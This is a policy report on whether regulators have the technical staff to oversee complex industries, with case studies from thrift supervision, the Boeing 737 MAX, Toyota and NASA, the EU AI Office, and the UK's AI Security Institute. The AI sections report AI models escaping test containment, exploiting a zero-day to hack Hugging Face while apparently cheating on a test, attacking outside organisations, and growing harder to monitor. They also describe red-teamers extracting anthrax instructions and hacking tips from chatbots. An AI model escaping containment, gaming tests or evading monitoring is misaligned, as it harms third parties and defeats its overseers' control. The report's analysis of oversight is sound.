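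An office move in the 1980s gives a better idea of what happens when experienced supervisors leave. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which mainly made home loans. In 1983 the regional body that supervised thrifts in five southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas at a few months' notice. Of the 48 employees in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and they divided almost 500 thrifts between them. A few years later, three thrifts per supervisor was considered the normal maximum.

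Federally chartered thrifts faced the same rules nationwide, so a change confined to those five states is unlikely to have come from the law. Thrifts there increased their risky property investments by about 7 percentage points of total assets compared with thrifts elsewhere. They also grew faster and used accounting tricks to make their capital look larger. Similar commercial banks in the region had a different supervisor, and Kandrac and Schlusche found no such pattern among them. More of the affected thrifts later failed, and their failures cost the public insurance fund more, partly because officials were slower to close insolvent ones.

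In the thrift system, examiners checked the accounts for technical breaches but had no authority to judge what a loan was worth. Supervisors could make that judgment and press a thrift's board to act on it. Most of the immediate staff losses were among supervisors, which fits the idea that companies respond to officials who can judge substance. But the number of examinations also fell sharply, and a district left with two field supervisors had lost manpower as well as skill, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of skill.

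An agency may be able to relieve a shortage of expert staff by borrowing them from elsewhere. In 1986 the national board sent in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks, according to slides for *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*. An earlier version of the paper reports that the extra risk-taking then stopped. But the borrowed staff already knew how to supervise thrifts, and other districts had them to lend.

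### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets the manufacturer's employees check much of the design on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees were called authorised representatives, and Boeing paid their salaries.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, is the fullest official account. It attributes the crashes to Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, and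 to "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists five main factors, including "conflicted representation", meaning the divided loyalties of Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA.

The FAA decided which parts of the certification work to delegate and could take any of them back. Its engineers could question Boeing's documents, and its pilots flew the aircraft. But the agency could not ask good questions about a function it did not know was important. Boeing first presented MCAS as a minor aid for rare manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and roughly quadrupled how far it could move the tail. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change but key certification engineers did not. The problem was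 poor cooperation inside the agency, which more engineers would not necessarily have solved.

An international panel of aviation authorities reached a similar view in 2019. It concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for checking it were adequate. The panel thought delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed closely enough involved.

The authorised representatives might have filled the gap but did not. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed a response within about four seconds, and Business Jet Traveler lists faulty assumptions about pilots' response times among the committee's findings. Several of the representatives knew about the test, but the investigators found no sign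 that any of them had told the FAA.

The inquiry also found cases where the agency had the expertise and did not use it. FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists over whether debris from an engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

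A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating approval of critical design features. This targets the MCAS mistake quite precisely, but it does less about managers who overrule their engineers.

### Borrowing engineers from NASA

In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled millions of cars because a floor mat could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Many people suspected that newer Toyotas could also speed up on their own because of a fault in the circuits or software of the computer that opened the throttle. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had investigated complaints about Toyotas for years without finding such a fault, but it had very few specialists in electronics and software. When members of Congress asked in early 2010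 how it could be sure there was no fault, it had no convincing answer.

The Transportation Department asked NASA, whose engineers had long experience with software that must not fail, to investigate. Over about ten months they examined the throttle's circuits, analysed more than 280,000 lines of code and exposed cars to electromagnetic interference. Their February 2011 report found no electronic fault that could explain the reported high-speed incidents. It did find tin whiskers, tiny metal growths that can cause short circuits, in some pedal sensors. The engineers cautioned that failing to find such a fault did not rule one out, because the system was too complex for any reasonable amount of testing to prove it free of faults.

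Borrowing experts from NASA therefore got NHTSA an answer that it could not have produced itself and that the public had more reason to believe than Toyota's own assurances, but the dispute continued. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a fatal crash after Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, testified that defects in the throttle software could cause unintended acceleration. Barr, whose team had spent longer with the code than NASA had, also testified that NASA had relied on wrong information about whether the computer's memory could detect errors. Toyota denied that its software was defective. Whether or not it was, a visiting team with a deadline has to take some of what the company says on trust.

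The National Research Council reviewed the episode in *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (2012). It thought NHTSA had been justified in closing its earlier investigations, but was troubled that the agency had needed NASA's help to answer questions about electronics convincingly. It argued that no car regulator could realistically employ specialists in every relevant area of such a fast-changing field. Instead, it recommended a standing committee of outside technical advisers and a review of the skills that defect investigators would need. Later that year Congress told NHTSA to set up an internal council on vehicle electronics and software.

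NHTSA made slow progress. NASA's engineers had answered one question about one manufacturer and then left. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that NHTSA gave the staff who screened complaints too little training and supervision, and that its defects office did not follow standard statistical practice.

### How much of this applies to AI?

The procurement figures should not be applied to AI regulation. A procurement official controls the money, and the seller wants the contract. An AI company gains only permission to continue from an evaluation, and may have reason to reveal as little as possible. Mistakes are also harder to see in AI regulation. A bad purchase shows up in the accounts as an overrun, but a dangerous model that an agency wrongly passes looks just like a safe one until it causes harm. As in procurement, though, competence probably matters more when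 the work is complex and officials have discretion. Separate studies examine whether an agency can hire that competence from consultants.

The bank studies involve real regulation, but their results are clear largely because of a century of experience with bad loans. Everyone agrees that a bank with more unpaid loans is in worse shape. AI has no equivalent measure, so even an excellent AI regulator might struggle to show that it had made a difference. An experiment with pollution auditors in India also had a clear outcome to measure, but it changed the auditors' incentives rather than the regulator's skill. The thrift episode is the most useful of these cases for AI, because it shows how companies reacted to the loss of supervisors while the rules stayed the same. However, it involved an extreme cut, from a full team to two people, so we can infer little from it about what a regulator with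 30 engineers would gain from hiring ten more.

The MAX was the subject of an 18-month inquiry because of its crashes. There was no comparable inquiry into aircraft that the FAA certified through delegation and that flew safely, so the MAX case can show how delegation fails but not how often. The FAA relied heavily on delegation between February 2009 and April 2018, and in that period no passenger died in an accident on a scheduled US airline. Hindsight also makes the question nobody asked about MCAS look obvious. Before the crashes, MCAS was one function among a great many, and an FAA with twice as many engineers might still have looked elsewhere.

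The case closely fits AI in one respect, which is that Boeing made MCAS more powerful after the original safety assessment, much as a developer might keep training a model after testing it. A duty to report such changes would help only if the report reached someone at the agency who could see why the change mattered.

AI changes faster than aircraft do, which makes the comparison harder. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the original 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), and the FAA could draw on half a century of experience with that aircraft. AI developers release major models every few months, and the methods for testing them change almost as fast. Experience, which was associated with lower prices among the Russian officials, would go out of date sooner in an AI agency, and the agency would have to keep renewing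 it. That favors relying on outsiders who stay up to date by doing the work. But NASA's study took ten months, by which time an AI company might have replaced the model in question. An agency with its own staff, tools and access could at least start testing the day a model arrived.

NASA could also help because it had experience with safety-critical software and was not a carmaker. The companies that build the most advanced AI models have much of the comparable experience with them. For an AI regulator, the closest equivalent to NASA is a government testing institute like the British and American ones, if it has staff to spare.

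## Does the European Union have the experts to enforce its AI Act?

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. The first four months suggest that it has enough skilled people to question a few AI companies closely, but it has yet to show that it can test their answers. At least one large member state was still setting up its national authority in 2026.

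### Counting the AI Office's staff

Published figures for the AI Office's staff in 2026 range from 36 to more than 140, mostly because they cover different units. The largest covers the whole Office and comes from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. A Polish member of the European Parliament had asked her whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. She replied in June that the Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

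Two of the Office's five units matter most for enforcement. The safety unit studies the systemic risks of general-purpose models, and the regulation and compliance unit handles investigations and sanctions, according to Soulier Avocats' *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put their combined staff at 71 around the time enforcement began. About half of the Office's staff work elsewhere, partly on promoting European AI.

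The only real discrepancy is in the size of the safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a lower figure in late July than Virkkunen had in June. People may have left, or Virkkunen may have included temporary staff. In late September the New York Times again put the unit at about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), so that is a reasonable figure to use.

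The Office has grown quickly. In December 2024 the German MEP Axel Voss counted about 85 staff, of whom only about 30 worked on implementing the Act. He wanted more than 200 people on that task within a year (Voss, 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules*).

| Date | People | Who the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about 85 | whole AI Office | Voss |
| December 2024 | about 30 | staff implementing the AI Act | Voss |
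| June 2026 | more than 140 | whole AI Office | Pisonero Hernández |
| June 2026 | more than 40 | safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| late July 2026 | 36 | safety unit | Stan |
| around 2 August 2026 | 71 | safety and compliance units together | Politis |
| late September 2026 | about 40 | safety unit | Uuk |

If the 30 people in 2024 and the 71 in 2026 did roughly the same work, the enforcement staff more than doubled in 20 months. The Office as a whole has also reached the Commission's original target of "more than 140" people. But the Commission set that target before the 2026 amendments gave the Office more to supervise. The Commission now expects about 40 more posts to open in the two enforcement units during 2027. If it filled every post and nobody left, the units would have about 111 people, although EU pay and recruitment rules may make this difficult.

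None of these figures shows how many people could run an evaluation. A "technical background" might mean a computer science degree from ten years ago or a job testing models last year. Cybersecurity experience prepares someone well to judge a hacking test but doesn't help much with a test about biological weapons.

### Would 160 people be enough?

Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank, judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Critics quote this figure most often. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech article, attributes the same demand to an open letter from eight think tanks and dozens of experts.

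The article compares the target of 160 with the 36 people in the safety unit, which makes the gap look larger than it is. Supervising a company also takes lawyers and investigators, and many of those work in the compliance unit. The two units have 71 people together, so reaching the target would mean slightly more than doubling the staff. If the Commission gets the 111 people it hopes to have, it would need about 50 more. The real gap is probably somewhat wider, because the compliance unit also works on parts of the Act unrelated to general-purpose models.

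Whether 160 is the right number depends largely on how often the Office should repeat companies' tests instead of reading about them. Suppose ten companies each release three major models a year, and the Office wants to test every model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If each test takes five people 20 working days, the total is

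10 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 20 = 12,000 person-days a year,

or 60 people who each work 200 days and do nothing else. The 20 days come from the Code of Practice, and the other numbers are invented.

Testing one model in five, or six a year, would take only 12 people, which the safety unit could probably manage now. If each of the six came from a different company, the Office would test a model from more than half of the companies every year. That may be enough to worry them if the tests are good. But if hundreds of models cross the Act's computing threshold, as some estimates suggest, even 160 people could test only a fraction of them unless they automated most of the work.

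### What the Scientific Panel can do

The Scientific Panel gives the Office access to 60 independent experts, but they are not additional staff. The EU created the legal basis for the panel in 2025, and the panel's role formally began that August, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025), which already predicted delays. The Commission did not appoint the members until June 2026, two months before it gained its enforcement powers.

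The panel advises the Office on systemic risks and can send it a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a general-purpose model may pose such a risk. An alert lets the Office investigate the risk without first finding that the company's documents are insufficient, but the Office decides how to respond. Panel members can also carry out evaluations for the Office. The panel cannot demand documents from a company, order changes to a model or impose a fine.

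The scientific panel's first known contribution to a case came after a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October, when members helped write the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from test environments. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. Asking about every instance is sensible because it stops a company from discussing only the incidents already in the news.

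When the panel first met in person on 23 November, it was still deciding what its initial work should cover. Its members have other jobs, mostly at universities and research institutions. If each gave the Office ten days a year, that would total 600 days, or the work of three full-time employees. This would be very useful when the Office needs a virologist for a week, but it wouldn't be enough to review a large number of Model Reports. The Office has tried to fill some of the gap by appointing a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, to support model testing, and by paying outside contractors.

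### What the Office has done since August

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people, or an AI system, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said the Office had left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

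*EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters interview with Virkkunen carried by Dunya News, reports instead that more than 30 companies first received questions about safety and security and later received questions about copyright. Euractiv's version is closer to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. He writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. That would make little sense if everyone had received the same safety questions.

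The Office called these letters "simple" requests. If a company doesn't answer one, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for failing to reply. The maximum fine is 1 percent of worldwide turnover or 7.5 million euros. The top percentage for breaking the Act's main rules on models is 3 percent.

On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient. In November the Commission asked the two companies for more detail and, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder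 to monitor.

Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. By 6 December, the AI Office had asked many questions but had not announced a model evaluation, a formal investigation or a fine.

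Four months is a short time by the Commission's own standards. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, began to apply to the largest ones in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but it issued no fines in the first year. Christoph argues that the early cases still changed how platforms behaved, because the companies could see that the Commission was willing to use its powers. He also points out that the team behind those cases had more staff to draw on and years of experience in competition law.

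Requests for information are weaker evidence of technical skill than an evaluation would be, because a lawyer without technical training can send a questionnaire. In Lukyanov's model of inspectors, even an audit that finds nothing reassures companies that the inspector can carry one out. The Office has shown some signs of skill in handling the replies, since it takes technical judgment to decide that a company's documents on a containment failure leave too much out. Mätzler, a compliance lawyer, also credits the Office with having "done its homework". He has an interest in clients taking the regulator seriously, though he would also have seen the questions.

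### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol, broke out of a secure test environment. They reached the internet using a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. They then hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan says they were trying to cheat on the test. Anthropic later disclosed that a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

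This does not prove that the AI Office lacks experts, because the AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the exemption clearly covers these incidents, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer had put into service.

The Commission disagrees. An unnamed official, also speaking to Euronews, accepted that the Office could not police the testing phase but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bloomberg's sources mentioned another possible argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks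 properly during internal research.

The comparison with a virus is a good argument for having such a rule, but it doesn't show that the EU has passed one. A model that breaks into someone's server has affected the market, but its developer has not offered it to anyone. The argument about risk assessment seems to apply more easily to a company that already sells advanced models in the EU and must keep assessing and reducing their risks. Even then, the company would reply that the exemption protects this kind of work, and the courts may have to settle the question.

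In July the Office lacked both legal power and skill. Even with 200 engineers, it could not have insisted on inspecting OpenAI's test environment beforehand, because its enforcement powers had not begun and the exemption for testing would have stood in the way even if they had. If the law had covered testing, the 40 or so people in the safety unit would still have had to pick the right company and the right test, then notice that the model could reach the internet through a flaw nobody knew about. A good security engineer might have asked why a model with strong hacking skills was running on a machine with any outside connection, but even a much larger team could have missed the flaw.

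Technical skill mattered more after the incident. To judge the companies' replies, officials have to work out what the models did, whether the logs are complete and whether the new precautions would have stopped the escape. The legal dispute also raises a technical question, because the exemption covers testing before a model goes on sale, but developers keep testing models afterwards. The Office may therefore need to find out how much the version that escaped differed from one that customers could already use, which a lawyer cannot tell from the model's name.

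The Office must also rely on companies to report escapes. According to Euronews, panel members warned Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported and that leading companies are building increasingly powerful models with inadequate safety and cybersecurity practices. Extra engineers could help the Office notice when a company's account is incomplete, but they would help less with unreported incidents unless the Office also had a right to inspect test environments. The Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may be its best source of information about such incidents.

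### The Commission and its critics

The Commission rejects the idea that the Act is too weak or out of date. Virkkunen told Reuters that the Act covers the whole life of a model, and that lawmakers had anticipated new developments by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring. In September, after questions about OpenAI's agents, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that in extreme cases the Commission could withdraw or recall a model. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents before.

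The staffing argument in this defence is reasonable. The Act requires companies to do and pay for most of the testing, so the Office needs enough experts to recognise poor work and follow it up. That takes far fewer people than doing all the testing itself.

Pour Demain, two other non-profit groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell were among those who signed an open letter to EU leaders in November. The signatories argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to check claims about, for example, computing power and evaluation results. They also wanted the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market.

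Verifying how much computing power a company used to train a model takes technical knowledge. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The total is about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If the company reports that its chips ran 10 percent less efficiently, the total falls below the threshold. Someone without an engineering background could check the multiplication but would have to accept the efficiency figure, while an engineer would know to ask for records of what the chips were doing.

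Voss, who complained about the Office's size in 2024, was still dissatisfied in the autumn of 2026. According to Uuk, Voss thought enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and the Commission's working methods were unsuited to a fast-moving field. He belongs to the same German party as the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, so party rivalry alone does not explain his criticism.

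Political reluctance may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of expertise. The New York Times found that staff and budget constraints had hampered enforcement, and that fears about European competitiveness had slowed the Act down. It reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more firmly, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow. Even if an excellent technical team showed that a model broke the rules, the commissioners would still have to decide whether to act.

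### More work for Brussels, more time for the capitals

The Commission proposed its amendments to the AI Act in November 2025 as part of the digital omnibus package. They affect the Office and the national authorities in opposite ways.

The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The proposal would have delayed them until as late as December 2027, depending on when technical standards and assessment bodies were ready. The final version sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that EU law already regulates. The delay for standalone systems gives national authorities 16 more months to find staff, but it also postpones protection for the people those systems affect.

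The Office's powers over general-purpose models still began on the original date. The amendments also gave it many AI applications to supervise, including chatbots built by the company that made the underlying model. A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. Christoph thinks the extra supervisory work worsens the Office's staff shortage.

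Central enforcement makes sense as a way to use scarce experts. It is hard to investigate a chatbot without understanding the model behind it, and it would be wasteful for 27 countries to build separate teams for the same few products. Central enforcement may also avoid a weakness of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which relies on national authorities. Critics say some of those authorities have too few resources and apply the law inconsistently.

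Centralising the work still leaves some boundaries between teams, as the supervision of ChatGPT shows. OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models, so the AI Office supervises it under the AI Act. The Commission has also designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which a different Commission team enforces. The AI Office looks mainly at the model, while the other team looks mainly at how the service affects its users. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, has recommended that the two teams link their risk assessments and develop a shared way of rating risks, as Uuk reports. Decarolis and colleagues found that cooperation accounted for most of the variation in American bureaus' ratings, which is a reason to take her recommendation seriously.

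### One national authority or many

National authorities oversee most other AI applications. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), market surveillance authorities can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines, although a separate authority may do this for financial institutions or the police. Their technical staff is much harder to judge than the AI Office's. Member states had to report to the Commission on their authorities' funding and staff by 2 August 2025 and must report again every two years. The next reports are due in August 2027, four months before the first high-risk rules apply, which leaves little time to hire if they reveal a shortage.

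Enforcement depends more on whether people with technical skill can work on the cases that need them than on how many authorities a country has appointed. A government can meet its legal duty by naming an existing regulator that has no AI specialists, and a country with ten authorities may have fewer engineers than a country with one.

Poland chose to create one new body, KRiBSI (its Polish initials). The Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap* presents this mainly as a way to manage scarce resources. A government that cannot match private salaries will find few specialists, so it should keep them together. Suppose that a proper check of a high-risk system takes a machine-learning engineer, a statistician and a security tester, and that a country can hire three of each. In one agency they can form three teams, but if each works at a different regulator, no regulator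 can carry out the whole check.

France, by contrast, plans to divide supervision among bodies that already know the sector concerned, according to Mondaq's *AI regulation distribution of responsibilities between French national authorities*. For example, the data protection authority, CNIL, would oversee AI used in hiring and managing workers, as well as the ban on certain police uses of live facial recognition and similar technology.

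The case for this is that enforcement takes more than technical skill. An engineer can show that a hiring tool rejects more women than men, but judging whether the difference is justified requires knowledge of employment law and the job. A medical regulator is more likely than an engineer to know which of a diagnostic tool's mistakes would harm patients. Best and colleagues also found that Russian purchasing officials who specialised tended to get better results, although they specialised in products rather than in regulation.

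Poland has tried to get some of the same benefit by giving the competition authority, the financial supervisor, the broadcasting council and the telecoms regulator seats on KRiBSI. This brings sector knowledge into the final decision. It may do less to improve the testing, because a financial supervisor who first sees a credit-scoring case when it reaches the board cannot easily change what the engineers measured. The Boeing case is a warning, because even within a single agency, news of the change to MCAS failed to reach key engineers.

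After pressure on the budget, the February 2026 draft of the Polish law placed KRiBSI's day-to-day enforcement unit inside the Ministry of Digital Affairs. This is in tension with the Act's requirement of independence, because a minister who controls the engineers' budget could influence which systems they have time to examine, even without giving them an instruction. Poland may therefore concentrate its experts but leave them dependent on a politician. The law was also still a draft six months after the August 2025 deadline for member states to name their authorities.

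Ireland is often grouped with France because both rely on many existing regulators. In September 2025 the Irish government named 15 of them as competent authorities, but it planned a central AI office to coordinate them and give them access to shared technical experts. Under this arrangement, a financial or medical regulator still makes its own decisions and borrows an engineer when it needs one.

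For a small country this looks like the better compromise, if the central team is permanent and has enough people to lend. One weakness, which the Toyota investigation exposed, is that borrowed engineers eventually leave. An Irish regulator would need at least one or two people of its own to recognise a technical problem, ask the central office for the right kind of help and understand the answer.

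## What do the British and American testing institutes show?

The EU gave its AI Office legal powers before the Office had shown that it could test a model. Britain's AISI, by contrast, has spent three years testing leading models but cannot make a company do anything. Its American counterpart, CAISI, cannot either, and in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. The two institutes are a rough test of how much expert staff can achieve without legal power or, in the American case, much independence.

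### UK AISI's staff and money

In August 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute reported about 250 staff, some 90 of them technical, or a little over a third. By June 2026 its website listed more than 100 technical staff, with separate policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the whole institute at "roughly 100 employees" in May, but that figure probably covers only the technical staff. The 2025 total is still the best guide to the institute's overall size.

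The British institute has a budget of £66 million a year, about $88 million, and priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute but did not say over how many years. If spread over three years, the money would raise the annual budget by about 60 percent.

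### What its testers have found

Much of the work is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions until it produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The red team also got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

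In April 2026 the British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back because of its hacking ability. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

Because the institute tests many companies' models, it can also measure trends that no single company's report would show. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the AI minister, cited its finding that the length of the hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, or more than fivefold each year. Most of the newest models were well above that trend. The AI Security Institute also found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to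 ten months for most of 2025. So when a closed model gains a dangerous hacking skill, a government may have less than half a year to prepare before the skill is freely available.

Good tests require money as well as skill. The UK institute warned in July that cheap evaluations can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An agency with excellent engineers but too few chips could therefore give false reassurance.

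The institute has also lost control of a test, despite its skill at breaking other organisations' safeguards. Narayan listed it with OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations whose AI agents had acted in ways their operators did not intend. The institute's testers had deliberately given the agent internet access. The institute stopped the work, investigated and published its findings, and it is now tightening internet access and monitoring tests as they run. Narayan said that existing security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented all the incidents.

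### What companies may refuse

A company can decline to give the institute a model before release or to share its training methods, and The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers do not receive details of those methods. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or act when the institute disagrees with them about a model's safety. The committee wants laws to fill ten gaps, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model or halt its release.

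Most leading developers cooperate anyway. The institute gives them expert testing, and Xander Davies, who leads its red team, says companies try to fix the flaws it finds and report back. The institute can raise the chance of detecting a dangerous model, but there is no fine for releasing one. Companies have other reasons to listen, such as their reputation and fear of an accident, but those reasons may weigh less when a competitor is about to launch.

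Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 showed the limits of cooperation. The institute tested both models before launch. In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer said the institute had found ways around the safeguards, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have the power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister confirmed the tests but defended the existing approach. Neither said whether Anthropic had fixed the flaws before launch, so it is unclear how much danger remained.

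In September the institute lost its early access for 17 days. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. A British law would only partly solve this problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but an American company whose own government told it to withhold the model from the institute might launch later in Britain or not at all.

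The institute has had more influence on the British government. On 29 November its directors wrote to the prime minister about AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and proposed four principles for an international agreement. One is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

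Burnham said that his intervention had come partly from the institute. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The experts had changed what the prime minister said, but companies could still refuse to cooperate.

### The British regulators that hold the powers

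Most legal power over AI in Britain lies with regulators of a sector or an area of law, such as finance, medicines or data protection. In a written answer in April 2026, Narayan said the government believes that "the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of ..." (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). These regulators can act against a company that uses an AI system unlawfully, but they may not have anyone who can test the system.

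In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, commissioned by the government's Office for AI, examined how ready UK regulators were to regulate other people's AI and to use AI in their own work. The study drew on interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes and in different sectors. It found gaps in readiness for both tasks among individual staff, within whole organisations and across the regulatory system. Many regulators were at an early stage, and they described similar obstacles, including too little knowledge, money and coordination, and difficulty attracting and keeping skilled people.

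The study proposed a shared hub to pool experts, build common tools and train staff. Regulators would join voluntarily, and a politically independent centre of AI expertise would host it. That description fits the Turing Institute itself, which therefore had an interest in the recommendation. The interviews recorded how regulators saw their own readiness, but nobody tested whether they could evaluate an AI system. Still, an agency has little to gain from admitting that it lacks skills, unless it hopes for more money, so the admissions deserve some weight.

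The government's later measures were more modest. In February 2024 it announced £10 million to help regulators develop AI skills and tools, less than a sixth of what UK AISI now receives in a year. That April, four regulators with digital responsibilities began piloting a service to advise businesses on new products. Neither measure gave the regulators a shared testing team. In the 2026 answer, Narayan still referred to a commitment to "boost their capabilities". In June, according to Parallel Parliament, a speaker in the Lords proposed a short law that would make existing regulators adopt common AI principles, but this would not provide them with engineers either.

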